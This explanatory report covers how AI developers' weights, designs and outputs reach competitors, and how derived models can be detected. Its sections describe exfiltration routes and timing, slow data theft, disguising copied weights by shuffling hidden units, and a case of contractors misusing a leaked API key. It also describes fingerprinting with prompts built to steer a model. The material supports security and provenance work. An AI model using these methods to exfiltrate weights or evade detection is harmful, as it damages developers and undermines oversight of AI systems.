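# How model weights, designs and outputs pass between competing AI developers: evidence, detection and policy

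## What one AI developer can take from another

A large language model is a computer program that produces text or code by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China, compete to build the best ones. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Much of what that money buys is information, which a rival can copy. The methods range from reading a published paper to breaking into a computer, and what the rival gets varies a good deal from one to another.

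### How a language model is built

Every model has an architecture, which specifies the network's layers, their sizes and how they connect. Most current language models are variants of the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. These start out random, and the network can do nothing useful until training adjusts them.

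Most of the computation happens in pretraining. The developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the network predicts the next token better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but tends to continue a text when a user wants an answer. To make it usable, developers post-train it, first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the good ones more likely.

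*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes two models. The larger has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are used to process any one token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. For post-training, the company first made specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate all of them.

A developer can sell access to a model while keeping the weights on its own computers. Customers send queries and receive answers through an API (application programming interface). Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API. The customer supplies examples, and the provider uses them to alter the weights, which the customer never receives. An open-weight model has weights that the developer has published for download, usually under a licence. Anyone with suitable hardware can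 run it, and the developer cannot take back copies that have been downloaded. People can also alter its weights to make a derived model, by training it further, pruning it (deleting parts of the network that contribute little) or merging it with other models (combining their weights).

The size of the final training run is an incomplete guide to where the value in a developer's work lies. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes enough about its Olmo models for outsiders to work out what they cost to train. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the reasoning model with 32 billion weights took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, including nine days of post-training, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the final runs for the whole Olmo 3 family used 1.49 million chip-hours, while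 trial runs, failed runs and searches for good settings used 6.85 million, or 82% of the total. For each chip-hour of the final run, experiments took about two chip-hours in pretraining and 39 in mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data where much of the work is finding the right mixture.

Commercial developers show a similar pattern. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development. Their figures for two smaller Chinese companies were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest of the spending is an upper limit on what a follower could save by learning the results of a competitor's exploration without paying for it. How much followers actually save is unclear. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier should need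 fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fitted this prediction but Z.ai did not, and three companies are too few to test it conclusively.

### Weights, architecture, know-how and outputs

Of the four things that can pass to a competitor, the weights are the most complete, because the data, computing and engineering have already gone into them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists only two other requirements for using them. One is the hardware to run the model, which costs far less than the hardware to train it. The other is the architecture, which the recipient may be able to work out from the weights, because they come in arrays whose number and dimensions follow the layers of the network. The recipient can then sell the model's answers, remove its safeguards or train it further.

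A recipient of a model's weights still lacks the means to make the next model. This is true even of an outsider who holds the weights lawfully. *Puro-2B* (2026), a paper on low-cost training, explains that nobody can reconstruct a training run without the exact data, the order in which it was used and the complete state of the training process. The weights may reveal some of the methods used to produce them, but not the failed experiments that led to those methods.

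Weights also leave the clearest trace. A derived model normally keeps much of its parent's numerical pattern, whereas two models that start from different random numbers end up with different values even if they share a design. An investigator needs the suspect model's weights to look for that pattern. If the recipient runs the model on a private server, the investigator can examine only its answers. Copying the weights may also leave a trace, because the files are large. At half a byte to one byte per weight, DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion weights take up 0.8 to 1.6 terabytes, and a security team can watch for a transfer of that size.

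A model's architecture can be described on a page. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes the design of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, using the configuration file released with the weights. The model has 93 layers, of which 69 use one method of relating tokens to each other and 24 use another. It also has 896 "expert" sub-networks, of which 16 handle any given token. An engineer could memorize these details and take them to a competitor, but the competitor would get only an untrained network and would still need data, chips and someone who knows how to train it.

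A shared architecture is also poor evidence of anything improper, because developers routinely borrow published designs from each other. DeepSeek's report credits earlier papers for the transformer, its training algorithm, and a scheme of connections between layers that DeepSeek modified. When a company publishes a model's weights, it also reveals the design. If a model is available only through an API, outsiders can sometimes infer parts of its design from its speed and answers, but any comparison then relies on a guess.

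Training know-how is what a developer has learned about making training work, such as how to clean and mix the data, which settings keep a long run stable, and how to reward a model during reinforcement learning. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) groups it with architecture as "algorithmic insights" and contrasts these with stolen weights. A stolen training method doesn't give the thief a working model at once, as stolen weights do, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. A company that had obtained this technique before its publication would have gained an advantage in successive generations of models. A recipient needs enough chips, data and skilled engineers to benefit from using a method,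 although one without them might sell it to somebody who has them.

Know-how is the hardest of the four to trace. It exists in code, documents and people's heads, and can be passed on in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some training tricks leave no visible sign in the model. Others are visible, but a competitor that uses one may have discovered it independently. Independent discovery is common enough that they count "shelf life", the time before a method goes out of date or somebody else discovers it, among the things that determine a method's value.

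Outputs are the answers a model gives to its users. A competitor can collect them and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Good training examples can take a lot of computing to make. The Olmo 3 team spent 4.9 million chip-hours on a supercomputer generating its own, in addition to the computing for training and experiments (these were AMD chips, so the hours are not directly comparable with hours on other chips). Collected answers can replace part of that work, but the competitor does not get the original model's weights or design, and it still needs a capable model to train. Bengio and colleagues add that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, since it requires a teacher model that already exists.

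Training on another model's outputs can leave evidence in the provider's records of who sent which queries, and in the student model, which may pick up the teacher's phrasing or characteristic mistakes. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. Customers can hide behind intermediaries, and the web now contains so much text from popular models that a developer can train on a rival's outputs without ever querying its model, or even knowing that it trained on them.

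### Permission, breach of contract and theft

The same material can reach a competitor lawfully or unlawfully, and a technical test will rarely show which. Building on a published paper is ordinarily lawful, as is using downloaded weights within the terms of their licence. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) lists models whose terms differ. Most of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models come under Apache-2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use, but the 3-billion-weight version has a separate research licence. Meta's Llama 3.1 comes under a licence that Meta wrote, and one of Nvidia's research models comes under terms that exclude commercial use. A company may therefore sell a product built on a Qwen2.5 model under Apache-2.0, but it would breach the licence if it did the same with the Nvidia model, even if its engineers took identical steps.

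Customers pay to use a model's outputs, but the provider's terms of service determine whether they may train another model on them. Breaking those terms is primarily a matter between the provider and its customer. The word "theft" is better reserved for taking what the owner kept secret, for instance by breaking into a server or copying confidential files before changing jobs. Trade secret law may apply in those cases. In public argument, people often use "stolen" for all of these, which makes it hard to tell what an accuser claims to have evidence for.

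### Access, use and gain

An accusation of copying raises three separate factual questions: whether the developer had access to the rival's material, whether it used that material in training, and how much it gained beyond what it would have achieved anyway.

In a hypothetical case, Alder sells a model through an API, and its records show that accounts belonging to staff at a competitor, Birch, sent 400,000 mathematics problems in three months. The records establish that Birch had access to Alder's model, but not that it trained on the answers. Birch may have been comparing the model with its own or checking an answer key, and the queries would look much the same. A former employee then produces a file showing that 50,000 of Alder's answers went into the training data for Birch's next model, which establishes use. The new model solves 74% of a set of test problems, up from 61% for the old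 one, and Alder attributes the whole gain to copying. But Birch had also doubled its pretraining data and paid mathematicians to write solutions. Measuring what Alder's answers contributed would require training the model again without them, which only Birch can do. If the retrained model solved 72%, Alder's answers would account for two of the thirteen points gained.

Whether evidence of access, use or gain helps establish the other two depends on the material. A convincing match between two sets of weights establishes both access and use, because using weights requires having them, and the gain includes at least some of the cost of pretraining. Everyone has access to a published architecture, and its use may be obvious, but neither is wrongdoing. Know-how is hard to assess because a developer can gain a lot from it without any record of access or use.

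Statistical tests for copying usually address whether one developer used another's model. Many report a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if the two models were unrelated. If only 3 in 1,000 unrelated pairs of models look as similar as the pair under suspicion, the p-value is 0.003. This does not mean there is a 0.3% chance that the accused developer is innocent. An investigator who screens 500 unrelated models and accepts any p-value below 0.01 should expect about five false positives, or results that link unrelated models. The reliability of a p-value also depends on which unrelated models are used for comparison, because models that learned from the same public web pages can resemble each other without any copying.

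## How model weights leave a company

A company that sells access to a popular model keeps many copies of its weights, because each group of chips that answers customers' queries needs a full copy in memory. These groups are often spread across several data centres. RAND's 2024 study of weight security listed five settings that need protection: training, research on the finished model, the company's own use of it, the public API, and "on-premises" deployment, in which another organisation runs the model independently. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers' researchers also sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, though the speaker expected companies to scale this back.

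Many people can reach these copies as part of their work, including researchers who train the model further, engineers who keep the service running and administrators who manage the storage. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have authorised access. Some argued that weights cannot be secure unless the number is cut to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

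### Intrusion, insiders and partners

Much of the vocabulary for discussing weight theft comes from the RAND study. Its authors interviewed more than 30 specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry, and compiled a list of 38 "attack vectors", or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. They sorted these into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
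- misusing passwords and other credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing that system, for instance through a less secure copy of the weights
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access to machines
- tampering with suppliers' software or equipment
- "human intelligence", such as bribing, extorting or planting an employee

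The AI-specific category includes distillation, although that does not yield the weights themselves.

Attackers have already used the great majority of these methods in the real world, mostly against targets other than AI companies. An intrusion usually combines several. The intruder gets into one employee's device or account, uses it to gain wider permissions, finds a machine that holds the weights and sends a copy out. The intrusion can start outside the company's own systems. In one of RAND's examples, a breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee had not installed the update.

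The experts also rated how feasible each method was for attackers of different strengths, from amateurs to the most capable states. They judged eight of the 38 methods likely to be infeasible for criminal groups and ordinary insiders but feasible for states. A company that has planned only for criminals may therefore have no defence against those eight.

Insiders already have valid accounts and know where things are. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, although they disagreed about much else. Insiders sometimes take material other than weights. A US jury convicted a former Google engineer of trade secret theft after he took confidential documents about the company's AI infrastructure. Weights are harder to take than documents, but an employee who can copy them needs no further skill to pass them on.

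Partners that host a model hold copies of its weights that the developer does not directly control. In October 2023 OpenAI said that it distributed its unreleased weights only to Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Even with a single partner, the developer relies on another company's staff, buildings and records. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists requirements for partners that host its models, including equivalent security controls, protection against insiders, and logs of who did what.

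### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

The two best-known losses of language model weights involved no break-in. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered them to approved researchers under a licence that excluded commercial use. About a week later somebody on the message board 4chan posted a link to the files. Meta had given the weights to many outsiders, and a leak required only one of them to pass on a copy. Anyone could then run or modify the models without Meta's approval.

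In late January 2024 a user uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. People who tried it noticed its answers resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral sold only through an API. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an older Mistral model, which the company had made by further training Meta's Llama 2. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning its weights were stored at reduced precision to save space, and Mensch said it also carried a watermark.

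RAND cites press reports of both incidents as evidence that a leading model has leaked irretrievably at least once and perhaps twice. The leaks gave outsiders, including competitors, access to the weights, but they are not evidence that any competitor built a product on them or gained much by doing so. Meta reduced the value of the leaked LLaMA files within months by releasing Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

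### Why an undetected theft is hard to rule out

There appears to be no public evidence, as of December 2026, that a competitor has trained on or deployed weights stolen from a leading developer. The most prominent recent accusations concern distillation, not stolen weights. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, FBI and CISA, warned that six China-based companies had used distillation to extract capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

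The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became known because the leakers wanted others to have the models. A competitor or an intelligence agency would want to keep stolen weights to itself. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the American think tank IAPS, reports that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed inside critical US networks undetected for months or even years. A victim that does discover a theft may also have commercial reasons to keep quiet about it.

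A smaller incident shows that a company can miss misuse of its own systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped Anthropic off in April 2026. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors could only query the models, and nobody took any weights.

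The lack of public evidence is more reassuring if thefts usually come to light. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% estimate that some competitor has stolen a leading model's weights, and thinks that one such theft in five would have become public by now. If none has, the analyst should lower the estimate only to about 8%. If nine thefts in ten became public, the estimate should fall to about 1%. Nobody knows the true rate, but the accounts of RAND's interviewees suggest that it is low for state operations.

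A developer can download a competitor's open-weight model and test whether its weights were derived from the developer's own. The lack of reported thefts is therefore much better evidence that open-weight models were not built from stolen weights than that no thief is running stolen weights on private servers or using them only to generate training data.

TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report whose authors concluded that neither existing data centres nor the AI companies were secure enough to stop a state from stealing weights. If they are right, a capable state could have stolen weights, but this alone does not show that one did.

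### Limiting outgoing data

The size of the weights also gives the defender time, though less on a faster connection. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it at 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. Data centres usually have much faster connections. At 10 gigabits a second, copying it would take a little over 13 minutes, less time than Anthropic needed to shut out the contractors once it knew about them.

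A company can slow the theft of model weights by capping the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold them. Customers need not notice, because the answers they receive are tiny compared with the weights. A token of English text takes up roughly four bytes, so a service that sends a million tokens a second needs about 32 megabits a second for the text, plus some overhead. A sudden transfer at many times that rate would stand out, and the system could block it automatically.

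Slow theft is harder to detect, because a thief who stays hidden for 90 days can remove the whole terabyte at about 1 megabit a second, a small fraction of the service's normal traffic. Quantising the weights to half a byte each would halve the amount to move, usually with some loss of quality. The defender therefore has to track where data goes over weeks, as well as how fast it leaves. The cap is also harder to apply to training and research, where staff have legitimate reasons to move very large files between sites, and it doesn't prevent someone from carrying a terabyte out on a portable drive.

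In May 2025 Anthropic described its own caps on outgoing data as preliminary and experimental. It expected to lower them over time until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. It had already benefited from having to work out what data was leaving its systems and why. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

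### Fewer copies, joint approval and confidential computing

Other defences limit how many systems hold the weights and how many people can copy them. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, since a company cannot monitor copies it has lost track of. It also recommends that staff work with the weights only through software that lets them run or train a model but not copy the whole file. This gives researchers less freedom, because an engineer who wants to inspect the weights in a way the software does not support has to ask for a new tool, which somebody must build and check.

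Joint approval means no one can open the weights alone. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission, which expires automatically after a limited period. An intruder who takes over one account therefore still needs another person's approval. Joint approval is weaker against two people working together, or against a colleague who approves requests without reading them. It also slows urgent repairs.

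Confidential computing protects model weights while they are in use, when they are most exposed. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them, and someone who controls the machine might read them then. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted copy inside a protected part of the hardware that even the machine's operator cannot read. The owner's system releases the decryption key only after checking a record, signed by the hardware, that shows which software is running. A developer could then let a cloud company host its model without trusting that company's staff with the weights.

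The owner still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the software inside the protected area, since a flaw in the chip or the software could expose the weights. Homomorphic encryption would be a more complete solution because it allows calculation on encrypted weights without decrypting them, but it is not yet practical at the scale and speed that large models need, according to a paper on confidential inference that Anthropic published. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although in mid-2024 they considered it not ready for everyday use with AI models.

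### Security levels and what developers claim

None of these measures is enough on its own, because an attacker needs only one way in. RAND therefore grouped them into five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
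| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies, insiders | Restricted software for using weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Confidential computing, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
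| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

Experts largely agreed about the first two security levels and increasingly disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND offered its lists of measures as a guide, not a pass-or-fail standard, so a claim to meet SL3 can mean different things at different companies.

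The leading developers' public documents make few claims of that kind. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, with more than 100 new security controls and 5.2% of its employees in security and related roles. The standard covered roughly the same attackers as RAND's SL3, such as criminal groups and corporate spies, but fewer insiders. Among employees, it covered only those who had no access to the systems that process weights and could not request it. It excluded state programmes that targeted Anthropic specifically, as well as employees who had that access or could request it, even though they were the people best placed to copy the weights.

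Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's scale to recommend security levels for the whole industry. For models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research, and SL4 for models that could replace any of its teams of AI researchers at similar cost. Google adds that its actual security may often exceed these levels. But it allows itself to accept a lower level, for example if its protection matches what other developers apply to similar models, so weak security at one company can become a reason for weak security at another.

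Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's revised safety policy. The policy includes SL4 in its recommendations for the industry, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". IAPS argues that companies are likely to invest too little in security because each pays for all of its own precautions but bears only part of the harm from a theft, which also falls on competitors and on national security. A company does have a commercial interest in protecting its weights, but that may not justify the cost of keeping out a state.

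METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies of this kind. Outsiders can learn from a policy what a company intends to do, but somebody independent would have to attack the company's defences and report the result to establish that they work.

Security against the most capable states, known as SL5, has moved from theory towards prototypes. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that a company could build an SL5 site with existing technology if the site only ran finished models. Some of the site's connections would be physically limited to carrying data in one direction. Because the design also requires fixed software and tight restrictions on who may enter, the report recommends it for national security, emergency services and pilot projects, but not for general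 use. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of a standard for such sites, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

Training and research are harder to isolate, because staff constantly change the software and move data in and out. In May 2026, Anthropic said in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it continues to update, that it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, largely to measure how much the security measures would reduce productivity, and had given less attention to the physical protection that a real site would need. It planned to run some models for users in isolated environments "in the near future" and aimed to harden its internal systems more broadly by July 2027.

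## Testing whether one model is a modified copy of another

A developer that suspects a competitor of building on its weights can compare the two models. If it can get the competitor's weights, it can run a white-box test, which examines the weights or the activity they produce inside the network. If the competitor offers only an API, the developer has to use a black-box test, which relies on the model's answers. White-box tests usually provide much stronger evidence.

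### Why separately trained models have unrelated weights

Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward network with thousands of hidden units. Each unit has one set of weights that determines which inputs activate it and another that determines its effect on the layer's output. These weights are random before training, so the units' positions are interchangeable. Training might turn the 311th unit into one that responds to dates. If the developer trained the model again on the same data from different random starting weights, a similar unit might appear, but it could be the 7,204th instead, and its weights would differ in detail.

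Swapping two units in a layer, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, doesn't change what the network calculates. A layer with only ten units has about 3.6 million equivalent arrangements, and two separate training runs on a real model will practically never arrive at the same one. But fine-tuning starts from an existing arrangement and adjusts it, so the 311th unit of a derived model still resembles the 311th unit of its parent.

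### The permutation test

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that two models started from independent random weights. The test treats everything else, including the training data, as fixed. Two models with independent starting weights therefore count as independent even if they learned from the same data or one was trained on the other's outputs. Detecting training on another model's outputs requires a different kind of test.

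The investigator calculates a similarity score for the two models, for example from the distances between corresponding weights. The next step is to make T copies of the first model, shuffle the hidden units of each copy at random, and score each copy against the second model. If the models are unrelated, the original order of the units has no special connection to the second model, so the original's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the copies' scores. The p-value is

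p = (1 + k) / (T + 1)

where k is the number of shuffled copies that score at least as high as the original. With 99 copies, of which 59 score as high as the original, the p-value is 0.60. If none of them does, it is 0.01.

The test needs no retraining, so it takes little compute. It assumes that the first model's training treated all hidden units alike. Standard training algorithms do, but a developer could break the assumption by giving units in different positions different learning rates. The test makes no such assumption about the second model, so a developer that knows how it trained the first can trust the false positive rate without relying on anything the second model's developer says.

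Ninety-nine copies can never give a p-value below 0.01, and scoring billions of copies would take too long. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by matching units. They compare each unit in one model with every unit in the other, then find the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. In a derived model, most units should pair with the unit in the same position. In an unrelated model, the pairing should look like a random shuffle. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the pairing preserves the original order:

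r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference in position between unit i and its partner. The investigator converts r into t = r √((h − 2) / (1 − r²)) and looks up the p-value in a table of the t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom. Because layers have so many units, a weak correlation can be strong evidence. With 1,000 units and r = 0.2, t is about 6.4 and the p-value is below one in ten billion.

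Each layer gives its own p-value, and Fisher's method combines them by adding their logarithms. If each of 32 layers had an unremarkable p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about 0.00000002.

Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on 21 open-weight models that share the design of Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama. Of the 210 pairs of models, 69 are related, and the tests identified all 69. The matching tests gave p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of the software's number format, when comparing Llama 2 with models derived from it, and p-values from 0.16 to 0.88 when comparing it with four unrelated models. One of the derived models, Llemma, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2's original training used. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, derives from the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, as Mistral's chief executive had said.

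To check whether shared training data alone could cause a false positive, the team trained two 7-billion-weight models on the same dataset with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The test did not find a match. Over four stages of training, up to 18 billion tokens, the p-values from four versions of the test were scattered between 0.03 and 0.93, much as chance would predict.

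A simple comparison of outputs did much worse. Meta derived CodeLlama from Llama 2, but CodeLlama's next-token predictions differed from Llama 2's slightly more than the predictions of an unrelated model, Amber, did. Further training on code had changed CodeLlama's behaviour without removing the inherited pattern in its weights.

### Disguised weights and different architectures

Someone who wants to hide a copied model can shuffle its hidden units after fine-tuning. This doesn't change the model's answers, but the units no longer line up with the parent's, so the basic test fails.

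Zhu and colleagues' more robust test relies on how most current models are built. Each hidden unit has two rows of incoming weights, the "gate" row and the "up" row, and multiplies their results. Moving only one row would change the model's answers, so a shuffle has to move both together. The investigator runs text through both models and matches units between them twice, once by the activity of the gate rows and once by that of the up rows. The two matchings agree if one model is a disguised copy of the other, even if its units have been reordered, but agree only by chance if the models are unrelated.

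This version has no mathematical guarantee, because nobody can list every possible disguise. In practice, its scores on 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, and every related pair scored almost zero. The researchers also replaced each of the 32 feed-forward networks in a Llama 2 derivative, one at a time, with a network twice as wide that they had trained from scratch to imitate the original. The test still linked the replacements to Llama 2.

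The test also works when the two models differ in size. Meta had said that it made its 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 by pruning the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. The test matched the smaller model's layers to the layers they came from in the larger one, and showed that the 8,192 units kept in the first layer were scattered across the original 14,336. An investigator could use the same procedure on a suspect model in which only some layers were copied.

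Other white-box methods compare weights. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) matches units in a similar way and then calculates a similarity score. It separated 60 related pairs from 90 unrelated ones without an error, in under 30 seconds per comparison on one Nvidia 3090 graphics card. But 90 pairs are too few to establish a very low false positive rate. Even if the pairs were all independent, a method that wrongly links 3% of unrelated pairs would have about a 6% chance of making no mistakes on 90 of them. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) estimates a p-value from a single pair of weight matrices and does not require running either model.

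### Comparing internal activity

Some white-box tests use the weights only to run the models and compare their internal activity. One is REEF, which makes this comparison with a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA), according to Wu, Zhao and Chen's *TokenPrint* (2026). The investigator gives both models the same prompts and records the activity in a chosen layer. The investigator then makes a table for each model showing how similar its activity is for every pair of prompts. CKA measures how similar the two tables are, from 0 for no common pattern to 1 for the same pattern.

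The tables describe relations between prompts, so shuffling the units does not change them, and the models can have layers of different widths. But activity also depends on what a model has learned. Two unrelated models may each show similar activity for two questions about chemistry, which raises their CKA score. The investigator must decide how high a score is suspicious. The permutation test largely avoids this decision because its expected result for unrelated models is known precisely.

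*AttnDiff* (2026) looks for more distinctive activity by putting a contradiction into a prompt and recording how this shifts the model's attention, the weighting it gives to each earlier token. In a pilot study, attention shifted in a similar way across models derived from the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, but differently in Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen was the only unrelated model in that comparison, so the pilot alone could not show how often unrelated models would look alike.

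### Traces of the training order

When the suspect model is available only through an API, the original developer may still know the random order in which it used its training examples, which no unrelated model could have learned from public data. Language models remember examples seen late in training better than earlier ones. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment that still shows traces of earlier writing under the new text.

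The developer takes a random sample of passages from its training data and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each. It then calculates the rank correlation between these probabilities and the passages' positions in the training order. A derived model should tend to assign higher probabilities to later passages. An unrelated model should show no correlation, even if it was trained on the same passages, because the developer shuffled them at random. The random shuffle also lets the developer calculate an exact p-value.

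The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but they become convincing over many passages. A correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of about 0.16 with 10,000 passages and below 10⁻²² with a million. Some passages are easier to predict than others whatever the order, which adds noise. The researchers reduced this noise by subtracting the predictions of an unrelated reference model, cutting the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

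The researchers tested 41 models derived from Pythia and OLMo, two families with public training records. The base models had between 1 billion and 12 billion weights. The researchers queried 100,000 tokens per model for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from small Pythia models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so their makers would have had to damage the models to avoid detection.

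The test also found a mistake in the public record about a Pythia model that researchers often use. The model was supposedly trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates, but its probabilities followed the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

Further training weakens the signal, though more queries can compensate. After one OLMo model had trained on another 544 billion tokens, the researchers needed 64 million query tokens to get a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. For a different version trained on 2.3 trillion further tokens, they needed 256 million to get below 10⁻⁴. A provider might notice a customer sending that many passages. Many APIs return text without probabilities, but the researchers could estimate the probabilities roughly from the text and still get low p-values.

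Testing is harder when the developer has only text generated by somebody else, such as posts on social media. Kuditipudi and colleagues counted how many eight-token sequences the text shared with each batch of training data, then checked whether later batches had more matches. With 640,000 tokens from an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30, no better than chance. Reaching 0.00026 took 19.2 million tokens. The developer can instead repeat the final stage of the original model's training several times, with the data in different orders, and check whether the original predicts the suspicious text unusually well by comparison. This worked with as few as 320 tokens on very small models, but lost its statistical power once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

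All these versions need a record of the order of the training data. For most commercial models, only the developer has that record, so outsiders cannot check the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers disclose the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

### Comparing answers

An investigator without a training record can look for similarities between two models' answers. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 do this.

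TokenPrint gives each model 250 fixed prompts, on subjects from geography to computer code, and records the 20 tokens most likely to come next. For each prompt, it divides the number of tokens that appear on both models' lists by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists, so lists with ten tokens in common score 10/30, or 0.33. It then averages these scores over all the prompts. The main version reads the tokens from a layer near the end of the network, which requires the weights, but five tokens per prompt from the model's final output, which some APIs provide, worked about as well.

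*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways but can choose only one of four options. It selects questions on which the original model clearly prefers one wrong option, whatever order the options are in, and unrelated models seldom choose that option. When the original was Qwen2.5-7B, Alibaba's instruction-tuned version gave the same answer as the original to 39 of the 40 selected questions, while the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B did so for ten. With 40 random questions the difference was much smaller, at 32 against 21.

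*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMPrint, a method that constructs its own prompts. Each prompt is an instruction to output a random word, followed by a string of tokens that an algorithm has adjusted until the original model gives one chosen token a slightly higher probability than another. A derived model should keep most of these arbitrary rankings.

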